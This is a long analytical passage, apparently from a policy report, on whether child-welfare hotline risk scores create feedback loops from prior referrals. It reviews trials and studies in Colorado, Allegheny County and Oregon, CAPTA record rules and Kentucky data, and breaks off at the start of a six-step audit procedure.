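The strongest evidence comes from Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could open the risk score after a member had read the allegation aloud. For the others, the screen showed no score. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment, so the trial compares families whose score was always available with families whose score almost never was.

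The model relied mostly on child-welfare records that the workers could already look up. Consulting the score was optional, but the teams recorded it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

Teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the score, but children in the score group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17). This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, exposure to drugs and confirmed maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group, which just reaches significance (p = 0.046). For 11 percent of the children assigned to the score group, the team tried to open the score and couldn't. These children serve as an accidental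 check, and they did no better than the control group.

Workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, which is the most important result for the feedback loop. In the control group, the screen-in rate was about the same at every score, and it stayed that way when teams could see the score. Showing teams a score built mostly on history therefore didn't lead to more investigations of families with more history. Grimon and Mills suggest two reasons. The current allegation often determines the decision, sometimes because state law requires an investigation. The agency had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

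Teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children screened in with the score, compared with 6 percent without it. Among children who scored 16 to 20, those whom teams investigated without the score had fewer recent hospital visits for possible maltreatment than those they dismissed. With the score, that difference disappeared, although the teams couldn't see medical records.

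The score also seems to have reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, which would mean that a score can also interrupt a feedback loop. Without the score, Black children in the lower half of the risk scale were 60 percentage points more likely to be screened in than other children in that half, but the rates were similar when workers had it. Only about 170 children, or 4 percent of the sample, were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The direction of the effect held under several definitions of race, but the 60-point estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

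Later calls show no sign of a strong feedback loop through new reports. Re-referrals were 5 percent lower in the score group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Re-referrals from police fell by 12.5 percent and those from school staff and other education professionals rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The trial was too small to show whether the score changed foster-care placements.

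### How the score may have changed the discussion

Surprisingly, a score improved decisions when workers didn't follow it. Grimon and Mills attribute this to the score reducing the effort of reading a family's file. A team with a few minutes per referral has to find the old reports, add them up and decide what they show. Because the score adds them up, the team has more time to consider what has changed since the earlier reports and whether the new allegation fits the pattern.

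For the child with six referrals from one shelter, a team that followed the score would investigate because of those referrals, while a team that worked as Grimon and Mills describe would notice the long file and then ask whether the seventh call reported anything new.

The meeting notes offer some support for this. Teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about time, mainly when the child had a longer record, and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

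But the word counts can't establish the explanation, because the list of time words includes "new", "current" and "now", but also "past", "prior" and the name of the state's record-keeping software. A team that talked more about old reports would raise the count as much as one that asked what had changed since then. Grimon and Mills also concede that seeing any number may have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

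### What a rule that followed the score would have done

Grimon and Mills could not legally use the software alone to decide which children to investigate, so they estimated what would have happened if they had. They ranked the control-group children by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30 percent.

When the rule and the workers agreed, Grimon and Mills could use the child's actual outcome. When workers had investigated but the rule would not have called for it, the researchers assumed that dismissing the referral would have done the child no harm, which favors the rule. When the rule would have called for an investigation but workers had not done one, the researchers tried a range of values for how much it would have helped.

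Even with this advantage, the rule did no better than teams with the score, unless an investigation brought implausibly large benefits. The teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that humans and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation therefore overstates the evidence on children's health. The evidence on who gets investigated is stronger. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without a score.

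Grimon and Mills also considered a milder rule that would make investigation mandatory at the top of the scale. When teams could not see the score, the children with a 20 whom they dismissed went on to have hospital records about 0.6 standard deviations worse than average. When teams could see it, the difference was only about 0.1 standard deviations. A mandate might have helped workers who had no score, but it would have added little for those who had one.

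### Why the Allegheny studies seem to disagree

Studies of the AFST have reported both that workers reduced the racial disparities in the algorithm and that the algorithm reduced the racial disparities in workers' decisions. Both can be true because the studies use different baselines.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which used corrected data from the county, gives these screen-in rates for referrals where staff had a choice.

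| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool, 2016 to 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone, same period | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Cheng and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that workers reduced the disparity by 10.8 points. The baseline is a rule that the county never used. Under that rule, about 59 percent of the Black and white children combined would have been investigated, compared with the roughly 47 percent that workers did investigate.

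A stricter rule would have produced a smaller gap. The tool flagged 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for mandatory screen-in, a gap of 11.7 points. A rule that investigated as many children as the workers did would fall between the mandatory rule and the looser one, so its gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points. That is still well above 7.1, so the main finding holds. The accuracy comparison does not hold, because the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data.

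Rittenhouse and colleagues compare referrals handled before and after workers had the tool, and find that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children fell by 3.3 points, from 10.9 to about 7.6. In the unadjusted figures, the screen-in rate fell by about 4 points for Black children and by less than 1 point for white children. The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 points, though the evidence for that is weaker.

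In the first two rows of the table, the same before-and-after comparison also shows a narrower gap, but only by 0.7 points. The studies differ on how much the gap narrowed. They also count different things (children in one, referrals in the other) and cover different years. Cheng and colleagues' data begin in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' data run from 2010 into 2019. The later study also found that the overall gap shrank when the tool was introduced and then partly returned. A cautious conclusion is that the tool didn't widen the gap in screening and may have narrowed it somewhat. Other changes at the agency could account for part of any narrowing, since neither study has a group of similar referrals that workers screened without the tool.

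Stanford researchers hired by the county used a third baseline, projecting the trend from before the launch and looking for a break in it. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that this first evaluation had only 17 months of follow-up and suggested that screen-in decisions became more accurate, particularly for white children. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) adds that accuracy may have fallen slightly on another measure.

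*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), the second Stanford evaluation, covered the LASSO version of the tool. It lists among the goals an increase in the share of "higher risk" children whom staff screen in. That goal is sensible for a screening tool, but it is also the first step of the feedback loop, so the same increase can be evidence of both success and a stronger loop.

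#### A smaller racial gap with a stronger loop

The racial gap can shrink even as the feedback loop grows stronger. Among Allegheny County's highest-scoring referrals, those with scores of 18 to 20, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65 percent. But screen-in rates in this band rose after the tool arrived, and the gap apparently narrowed because the county investigated more high-scoring white families.

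Some of those investigations found children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as a missed case if staff dismissed it and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of referrals involving Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of those involving white children, and high-scoring referrals account for the improvement. However, investigations not followed by a placement became more common among high-scoring referrals and less common among lower-scoring ones. These results would appear if the county had moved its investigators toward greater danger, as it would want, but also if it had moved them toward families that it and the courts tend to separate.

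### What workers did when the score was wrong

After the AFST launched, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some inputs, giving screeners wrong scores for part of the caseload. Most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, used the fault to test whether staff follow the tool blindly. Workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, but workers were less likely to follow a wrong score.

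This is reassuring about gross errors. Workers could avoid the fault's effects without detecting it because they also had the caller's account and the family's records, which still pointed toward the correct risk.

An inflated history is a different kind of error. The software counts the six shelter referrals correctly and the screener finds the same six in the file, so nothing on the screen contradicts the score. A worker could still discount the score after reading who made the calls and what happened after them, but the study of the fault doesn't show that workers do this.

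*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. It found no evidence that the experienced workers were better at compensating for wrong scores. If newer staff rely more on the score, its influence could grow as they replace experienced workers, even without a change in policy.

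The same study found that the fault affected Black and white families to different degrees, and that this helped explain why their screen-in rates differed at the same displayed score. An auditor who compares families by displayed score could mistake a software error for workers' bias. Cheng and colleagues and Rittenhouse and colleagues both avoided this by using recalculated scores.

### Workers who discount old records

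Most studies infer what staff think from what they decide, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of team meetings. In these meetings, teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 referrals soon after the county introduced a tool similar to the AFST. Only some teams could see the score.

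Workers knew that the score depended heavily on a family's history. One remarked that a referral with "29 priors" was bound to score high, and colleagues expected low scores for families with no record. When workers disagreed with the score, they often said it relied too much on the past. In one case, a team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the worrying entries were old and the agency had already looked into them. In others, workers complained that the score would not reflect a recent crisis, such as a divorce or a parent who had stopped taking medication.

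This partly guards against the loop. Workers also distrusted allegations from adults in the middle of a divorce, which count the same as any other call in a referral total. But the transcripts don't show workers consistently correcting for old records. They criticized the score only when they disagreed with it. When they agreed, they said it made sense and moved on, even if it was based on an equally old history.

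Workers also misunderstood what the score contained. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only record was a drunk-driving charge, but the Douglas County tool didn't use parents' criminal records. Workers called scores in the middle of the scale useless, and they never discussed the chance of placement displayed beside the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score had changed. In one, about unexplained cuts on a child, a score of 16 led the team to take the uncertainty more seriously. The other concerned an allegation of sexual abuse with a score of 20. Across the transcripts, the score was not significantly related to the decision to investigate. However, a larger randomized trial in the same county, which they cite, found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals, so the score may have a small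 effect.

The timing of the score may have affected how teams used it. Douglas County told teams to form a view before opening the score, whereas teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills saw it before they deliberated. People who have already agreed on an answer have a reason to explain away a score that conflicts with it. No study has compared the two orders. The Douglas County workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed since.

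### Morning sessions with the score, afternoon sessions without it

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies the effect of a risk-scoring tool launched in December 2021 in a large county in the western United States. Because of a limit in the case-management software, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and the study uses this accidental difference. Vaithianathan leads the group that develops such tools.

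In one study, teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the low-risk families they did screen in to the informal assessment track. In the main estimates, using the tool lowered the screen-in rate for low- and medium-risk referrals by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the adjustments, but didn't raise it for high-risk ones. The effects faded over time, even though staff were opening the score more often.

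The study is weaker than the difference-in-differences design described in its abstract, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon sessions before and after the launch. According to the limitations section, the researchers couldn't make that comparison because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings in the earlier period. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. It is unknown how much of that 11-point difference existed before the tool.

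The results on later reports are even harder to use. One comparison links the tool to a 3-point fall in re-referrals within two years, but in another the re-referral rate was 56 percent where teams used the tool and 51 percent where they didn't. The study therefore modestly supports the idea that an advisory score doesn't increase investigations of high-risk families, but it doesn't show whether the score changes the number of later calls.

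Haim and Vaithianathan also tested the effect of the display, which colored each score from green to red, by comparing referrals just on either side of each color change. At most boundaries, the two groups were handled about the same. But referrals just inside red were more likely to be investigated, and to be investigated formally, than nearly identical referrals in orange. The county had never told staff what red meant, but some seem to have treated it as a recommendation.

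The paper also describes how a family's history helps determine which referrals go to a screening team, an effect that comparing sessions could not detect. Under state law, a referral can qualify if the agency has screened out two or more of the family's other referrals, or assessed three or more, in the past 12 months. Other grounds include a child under six or an adult's criminal record. About a quarter of hotline calls meet none of the conditions, and a supervisor decides what to do with those. Two screened-out calls can therefore send a family's third call to the team, whatever the score.

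### Advisory scores and default rules

An advisory score leaves the decision to staff, while a default rule attaches an action to the score that happens unless someone stops it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services stresses that its screeners always keep their discretion, and staff did often override the default in the tool's first years. But screeners have less freedom to dismiss a referral than to investigate it when only dismissal requires a supervisor's approval.

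| Place | How staff see the score | What happened at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | Advisory, before the team deliberates | No increase in investigations |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Advisory, after a first discussion | Two decisions changed in 207 referrals; a slight increase in the larger trial |
| Western county | Advisory, color-coded | No average increase; some increase where orange turns red |
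| Allegheny County | Investigation is the default at 18 and above | More investigations |
| Northampton County | Advisory, for supervisors of investigations | More services and placements |

The first four rows suggest that a hotline score does little to strengthen the link between history and investigation unless the agency ties an action to it. These counties differ in many other ways, so the comparison is loose. Allegheny County allows a better one, because most of its referrals fall below the cutoff and come with a score but no recommendation. The tool increased screen-in rates mainly above the cutoff. High scores might have influenced workers more even without a default, but Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey's study of injuries uses a jump in investigations at the threshold, which shows that the default has its own effect.

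An advisory score can still add to the record when staff use it after the hotline stage. Baron and colleagues found that the score led to more placements and services in their Northampton County trial, even though supervisors had no default to follow. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

The effects also vary among agencies that appear to use similar tools, so an agency buying one can't safely rely on another's estimate of how much the score will change decisions. Eiermann's 2024 study of tools that staff consult during investigations covered 121 counties. It found that adoption reduced founded allegations by about 1 percent overall, but they rose among low-income children. The results differed from county to county, and the tools didn't reduce the chance of a later founded allegation.

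To illustrate how much a default could add to the loop, suppose that 1,000 referrals a year score 18 or more, that staff would investigate 600 of them without a score, and that one in five extra investigations ends in a founded allegation or an opened case.

| Policy | Investigated | Extra investigations | Extra findings or cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory score that staff don't follow | 600 | 0 | 0 |
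| Default that staff can override | 750 | 150 | 30 |
| Investigation in every case | 1,000 | 400 | 80 |

With overrides, the default adds 30 entries for every 1,000 high-scoring referrals, too few to cause a runaway loop on their own. But they all go to families whose scores were already high. Some of the 30 will record danger the agency would otherwise have missed, and later scores should reflect those.

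The first row doesn't rule out a loop, because the 600 investigations may reflect history. Workers who didn't have the score investigated high- and low-scoring children at similar rates in the Colorado trial county, but not in Allegheny County. The same default could therefore have a much larger effect in one county than in the other.

Agencies with advisory scores may not keep them advisory. Because the effects faded in the county they studied, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider investigating every referral with a high or very high score by default, with written reasons for any override. Those two bands contain about a third of the referrals that screening teams see in that county, while about a quarter met the high-risk rule in version 2 of the AFST. They argue that group discussion would keep the score from determining the decision. That may be right, but most of the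 model's predictive power comes from the family's child-welfare history, so the default would give old records an influence over investigations that workers there have mostly not given them so far. It might also protect children, as the fall in injuries just above Allegheny County's threshold suggests, and an agency would have to weigh that against the extra investigations.

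## Changing the inputs and watching for the loop

If an agency suspects that earlier referrals raise a family's score more than the danger to the child warrants, it can change how its tool counts those referrals, or keep the counts and adjust the scores. Oregon published before-and-after figures for adjusting scores by racial group. An agency can test the other changes on its own records, though some of their drawbacks are already clear.

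### Six ways to count the same referrals

The two children described earlier each have six prior referrals. One child's are injury reports from three sources. The other's are calls from a single shelter, of which four were screened out and two were unfounded. Suppose the agency investigated all six injury reports and confirmed three, and each child was referred once a month over the past six months.

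| What the model counts | Injured child | Shelter child |
|---|---|---|
| Every referral | 6 | 6 |
| Investigated referrals only | 6 | 2 |
| Founded referrals only | 3 | 0 |
| Referrals that lose half their weight each year | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Separate reporters | 3 | 1 |
| Referrals, up to a maximum of three | 3 | 3 |

Three of these rules distinguish between the children, but only because the children in the example have different findings and callers. The differences are less clear in real files.

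#### Dropping screened-out or unfounded referrals

Counting only the prior referrals that an investigator confirmed is the easiest change to explain to a family. But it would remove most of the record, since only about 7 in 100 referrals end in a founded allegation. Some of the lost information would be useful, because unfounded allegations also help predict later harm.

A screened-out referral isn't necessarily groundless either. Kentucky's panel on child deaths wrote in 2016 that screening out "may also serve to control workload", according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026). If so, a screen-out from a month when the office was short of staff may mean something different from one in a quiet month.

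Counting only founded allegations would also make the model depend more on the agency's own actions. The model would have no history for a family the agency has always screened out, no matter how many people have called. Dropping the calls would therefore remove one source of surveillance bias but strengthen the part of the feedback loop that comes from the agency's decisions.

A milder change is to keep the referrals but count them separately by what happened to them. Oregon's screening tool, which the state stopped using in 2022, did this, unlike version 2 of the AFST. In a November 2019 description of the tool, Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) listed more than 180 variables, including separate counts of reports assigned for investigation, reports that staff closed, investigations that found the child safe, and founded allegations of each type.

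Separate counts let the fitting procedure give a dismissed call less weight than a confirmed one. Suppose that each screened-out referral adds 0.02 to the log-odds, each unfounded one 0.10 and each founded one 0.40, and that both children would otherwise have a 10 percent risk. The shelter child's risk rises to 13 percent and the injured child's to 33 percent. Both were at 40 percent in the earlier example, where all referrals counted equally. The improvement depends on whether screeners and investigators judged the calls well. If they wrongly dismissed the shelter's reports, the model's estimate of that child's risk would be too low at the seventh call.

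#### Letting old referrals lose weight

In the AFST, a referral's weight drops suddenly on the day it leaves a time window. A smoother method reduces the weight a little every day:

weighted count = sum over referrals of 0.5^(age of referral / half-life)

With a half-life of one year, a call from a year ago counts as 0.5, one from three years ago as 0.125, and one from five years ago as about 0.03. This weighting would largely answer the ACLU's objection to marks that never expire. It would also shorten the feedback loop, because the entries from a needless investigation would soon count for little.

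Oregon's tool ignored history more than 18 months old because the state's uniform records began in August 2011 and the developers wanted every past report to have the same amount of history behind it. The limit also meant that no report counted against a family permanently. When Oregon DHS tested the tool on records for 144,166 children, 55 percent of those in the highest of four risk tiers were removed from home within two years, compared with 1 percent of those in the lowest. A tool can therefore rank families fairly well on recent history, though this test doesn't show how much the ranking would have improved with older records.

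The main loss is in cases of chronic neglect. If people report a child at ages two, five and eight, each call may look minor and will have faded before the next one comes. Fading also doesn't correct for how closely a family is being watched now, so the shelter's six calls still add up to 4.9.

#### Counting incidents or reporters instead of calls

If five people call about one bruise, a count of incidents records one event. Merging calls that arrive close together would change few files in Allegheny County, where such clusters are rare. Merging calls made months apart about the same event might change more, but it requires a record of what each caller saw. Neglect is also hard to divide into incidents. If a child goes hungry every weekend for a year, the agency could count one incident or 52, and a count of one would not show how long the hunger lasted.

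Counting separate reporters is better suited to custody disputes, because an angry ex-husband who calls eight times counts once. Oregon's list also appears to include reports made by the accused adult, which might help a model identify parents who report each other. But counting reporters also ignores repeat calls from a grandmother who keeps calling because nobody else sees the child. Agencies can't match anonymous callers, and people might be less willing to call if they knew software was tracking how often they did.

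The number of reporters can also reflect how closely a family is observed. A family that uses a shelter, a clinic and a food bank has more possible reporters than one that uses none of them. Several professionals may also make the same mistake, such as taking poverty for neglect. An agency should therefore check whether having a second or third reporter predicts injuries among families with similar contact with services.

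#### Capping the count

If the count of prior referrals is capped at three, a fourth referral doesn't raise it. This weakens the loop for the families most exposed to it. Putnam-Hornstein's study of injury deaths gives some support for a cap, because it supports counting the first report much more clearly than the sixth.

With the invented weights used earlier, capping six referrals at three would lower both children's predicted risk from 40 to 24 percent. The model still would not distinguish between them, and it would treat a child with 12 referrals like one with three. A gentler option is to take the logarithm of the count, so that each further call still adds something, but less than the one before. Either change has to be applied to every variable that the same call affects.

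### Oregon's adjustment by race

Oregon DHS argued that a developer can't make a model fair by leaving out race. If Black children tend to have more reports than others, the number of earlier reports can act as a proxy for race. The department therefore kept the inputs unchanged and set separate risk-tier cutoffs for each racial and ethnic group.

The cutoffs were chosen to balance two kinds of error. A false alarm is a high-risk rating for a child who is not later removed from home, and a missed removal is a low-risk rating for a child who is later removed. The table gives both error rates for the model that predicted removal. Oregon's codes probably stand for Black (BL), Hispanic (HS), Native American (NV), and white or Asian (WA).

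| Group | False alarms, before | False alarms, after | Missed removals, before | Missed removals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| HS | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| NV | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| WA | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The department summed up the result in one number, the error rate balance. For every pair of groups and each kind of error, it divided the lower rate by the higher, then took the smallest of the 12 results. A value of 1 would mean identical error rates across groups. The balance rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 81 to 79 percent.

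Accuracy is a poor measure of the change's downside. Only 7 percent of the children were removed, so a tool that rated nobody high risk would have been 93 percent accurate. The false-alarm rate is more informative. It fell for the NV group, which had by far the most false alarms, and rose for the other three groups, including Black children. Across the 144,166 children, the rounded figures imply roughly 4,000 to 5,000 more false alarms and about 400 fewer missed removals. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how a high rating affected a family.

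The adjustment also treated removal as the correct answer, which has the same drawback as using placement in Allegheny County. The inputs stayed the same, so an investigation could still lengthen a family's file and raise its next score. Separate cutoffs can narrow a gap in error rates without weakening this loop. They can also give two children with identical records different ratings because of race, so an agency would need legal advice before using them.

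### What the law lets an agency keep

An agency can score only the records it still has. The main federal rule on expunging records is in the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), which sets conditions for states that take its grants. According to ACF's *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Access to Child Abuse and Neglect Information, Expungement* (1997, updated 2011), these states must promptly expunge unsubstantiated cases from records that are open to the public or used for employment and other background checks. Child-protection agencies may keep the same information in their own casework files.

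Congress wanted to protect families from the public effects of unproven allegations, but it did not intend to stop agencies from using old reports in later risk and safety assessments. ACF suggests that a state could treat an unsubstantiated case as expunged for every purpose except investigating a new report. A parent may therefore hear that a case has been expunged while the hotline's software still counts it.

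The guidance leaves two gaps that matter for a risk score. It covers cases that ended as unsubstantiated or unfounded, but it doesn't mention referrals that the agency screened out, which have no finding. It also exempts any middle category in which there is "reason to suspect" maltreatment, so a state that uses such a category can keep more in its open files than a state that has only founded and unfounded findings.

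CAPTA allows but doesn't require agencies to keep these records, and state practice differs widely. In Pennsylvania, according to Allegheny County, an unfounded report is removed from the case-management system after 485 days. Downs and Barbee (2025) write in *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* that Kentucky creates a file even for a report it doesn't accept, and that the file can later count against the parent.

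The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 329* (2026) would have required whoever receives a report to "retain and store any information received" and to ask for the specific facts behind the caller's suspicion. The bill's last listed action is a floor amendment filed on February 9. Recording specific facts would be useful even to a critic of long files, because without them an agency can't tell a new incident from a repeated complaint.

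Deleting records also affects the model, because the developer's copy of old records may be more complete than the live system's. If a model was trained on records that included every unfounded report, and the hotline has since deleted such reports, the same variable measures different things in training and in use.

### The 2026 dispute over old referrals

In its June 2026 paper, *Recognize*, FREOPP objects that many states purge old referrals or limit access to them. It wants states to keep screened-out referrals and past investigations for internal use, because several calls that look minor on their own may together show growing danger. It also says Los Angeles County's model for supervisors was associated with 23 percent fewer deaths and near-deaths and about 20 percent fewer re-referrals. Those figures are for a whole program, so they don't show that screened-out referrals contributed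 to the result.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Child welfare and community norms* takes a similar position, criticizing agencies that keep screening out calls about a family even after removing one of its children. The post also considers it logical to investigate or closely monitor a mother who has lost a child because of neglect when she has another baby. That would go beyond any score discussed so far, because the family's record would lead to an investigation without a new allegation.

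The argument for erasure starts with the parent Downs and Barbee describe, who has a file even though the agency never accepted the report. Nobody investigated, so nobody cleared the parent, and a parent who doesn't know about the file can't correct it. A risk score makes this worse because the software never skips an old entry.

FREOPP's best argument is that past referrals can reveal patterns, which is a better reason to keep the records than to count them. A screener who reads six referrals can see that the injuries are getting worse or that the calls are coming closer together, but the total doesn't show either. If an agency keeps old referrals to spot escalation, its model should include variables that measure it, such as the time between calls or a change from neglect to physical abuse.

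Erasing old records would also hurt critics of these tools. FREOPP itself calls for independent reviews, regular checks for bias and repeated validation as reporting patterns change. Auditors can't do this work without old records, including those of families that the agency dismissed. A state could stop tools from using unfounded and screened-out referrals in scores after a year or two but let auditors see them with names removed. The federal guidance appears to allow this, since it lets agencies keep the records without requiring them to count every entry in a score.

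### Kentucky's memorandum and the children who died

In December 2025, a Kentucky legislative oversight committee asked its staff to describe how the state screens reports and to compile figures on their number and outcomes. The resulting memorandum, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 8, 2026), covers common critiques, including that the state does not link repeated reports and that its screening for neglect fails to distinguish poverty from neglect.

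Those two critiques have conflicting implications for a score based on prior reports. Linking repeated reports would show screeners more of a child's history and give any future model higher counts to use. But if many of the linked reports describe poverty, the higher counts would raise poor families' scores without identifying more danger. Kentucky would do better to fix the neglect criteria before it scores linked reports, or at least to record which neglect reports were only about a lack of money, food or housing.

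Focal News credits the memorandum with the following figures for 2025.

| What Kentucky did with a report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 58,778 | 49% |
| Did not meet the criteria | 33,827 | 28% |
| Flagged as needing resources | 27,695 | 23% |

Kentucky screens out either half of its reports or little more than a quarter, depending on how one classifies the last row. Downs and Barbee give a much lower total of nearly 55,000 reports for 2024–2025, perhaps because they count only reports that the state accepted. A buyer needs to know what each state includes in the denominator before comparing screen-out rates between states.

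Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk*, found that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. Focal News reports 79 such children among the cases the state's review panel examined in 2024 and 63 in 2025. These are grave failures if the earlier calls described the danger that later hurt the child, and a case review is the right way to find out.

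Case reviews can't show how well an earlier report predicts a death. The Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths from the year ending in June 2024. Of these 248 cases, 156 (63 percent) had earlier history with the agency. The review includes only cases in which a child died or nearly died, so the 63 percent measures how often those children had a history. A screener needs to know how often children with a history die or nearly die, and that depends on how common a history is among all the other children.

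Suppose that the state has one million children. The same 248 cases would then support very different conclusions.

| Share of all children with a history | Cases per 100,000 with a history | Cases per 100,000 without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 39 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 63% | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |

A history is a strong warning sign in the first row but not a warning sign in the last. Even in the first row, fewer than 0.1 percent of children with a history die or nearly die that year. The 79 cases with screened-out reports also amount to only about one for every 800 reports that Kentucky did not investigate in 2025. The chance per report is probably even lower, because the earlier reports had built up over several years.

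Case selection may also skew the results, because the panel reviews deaths and near-deaths in which someone suspects abuse or neglect, and officials may be quicker to suspect it when they already know the family. The results also depend on what counts as "history." The *Kentucky Administrative Regulations* define prior involvement as a recorded assessment or investigation before the death or near-death. By that definition, a child with four screened-out calls and no investigation had no prior involvement.

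To measure how well prior referrals predict harm, Kentucky would have to start with every child reported in a given year, including those it screened out, and follow them alongside similar children who were not reported. Putnam-Hornstein's California study did this with birth records, so it is better evidence than any count of children who died and were already known to the agency.

### An audit in six steps

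An agency can run the steps below on a tool it already uses, or ask a vendor to run most of them before buying a tool. Someone other than the developer should do the work. The ACLU's refits of the AFST kept referral history, so they don't replace the third step.

#### 1. Rescore families before and after an unfounded investigation

An auditor who has the model's weights and dated copies of its inputs can test for the loop using families whose investigation ended as unfounded and who received no services. For each family, the auditor scores the same imaginary new call as of the day before the earlier referral and again as of 30, 180, 365 and 600 days after the investigation closed, keeping the child's age and the new allegation fixed. The auditor then repeats the later scores without the entries that the investigation created, but with the original call still on file. The difference between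 the two sets of later scores is the effect of the investigation, separate from the effect of the call.

The warning sign of a feedback loop is that a large share of families move above a cutoff and stay there. In Allegheny County, a family's score should return to its original value once the county deletes the report. If it doesn't, either the deletion failed or the investigation created a record elsewhere, such as a jail record.

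#### 2. Split the history by reporter and finding

This step requires a table with one row for each earlier referral, showing the type of caller, the screening decision, the finding, and the child's later injuries and placements. The auditor should also mark callers who met the family through an earlier case, which will probably mean reading a sample of the files. The auditor can then compare how much each kind of referral adds to the score with how much more often children with that kind of referral are later injured than similar children without it.

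An entry that raises scores but isn't associated with more injuries may deserve less weight. Suppose calls from a parenting program add as much to the score as calls from doctors, but only the doctors' calls are associated with more injuries. The program's staff may be reporting minor problems they notice because they visit every week. They may also be preventing injuries, so the auditor should check what the callers described before recommending a change.

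#### 3. Retrain the model without the history

One way to test the history variables is to fit the model four times: with all of them, without screened-out referrals, without screened-out and unfounded referrals, and with no history at all. Each version would use the original training and test records, with each family kept in only one of the two sets. Each would also flag the same number of referrals, since a version could otherwise appear to catch more danger simply by flagging more families.

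Suppose each version flags 2,000 of 10,000 referrals, and 100 of the 10,000 lead to a serious injury.

| Version | Serious injuries among flagged referrals | Gap in flag rates between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All history | 60 | 12 points |
| No history, possible result A | 59 | 7 points |
| No history, possible result B | 45 | 7 points |

Result A is a warning sign because using history widens the gap and helps detect almost no additional danger. In result B, dropping history narrows the gap just as much but means missing 15 more injured children, so an agency should look for a better way to count history before removing it. The auditor should also examine the families that only one version flags.

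An agency that has retrained its model since launch can also compare the old and new weights. If the weight on history has grown but the history variables predict injuries no better than before, the increase is a warning sign of feedback.

#### 4. Investigate a random sample of low scores

If a tool wrongly gives a child a low score, the mistake can go unnoticed because nobody visits. Oregon's historical records help only partly. Staff had investigated 34 percent of the children in the lowest removal tier, and about 1 percent of the tier was later removed. But staff had chosen which children to investigate for their own reasons, a problem that a random sample avoids.

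The agency draws the sample from low-scoring referrals that it would otherwise screen out but may legally investigate. It sends investigators who don't know the score, and it needs their findings and, later, the children's hospital records. The warning sign is a rate of danger well above the predicted one, especially among children with short files. If investigators visit 300 families and find no child in serious danger, the true rate of serious danger is probably below about 1 percent.

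This is the hardest step to justify to the families, who face an investigation that their case didn't warrant. A voluntary assessment would be less intrusive, although the families who refuse might differ from those who accept. Either way, the agency should keep the results out of the data it uses for scoring. Otherwise the audit would lengthen these families' files and raise their later scores.

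#### 5. Compare outcomes with hospital data

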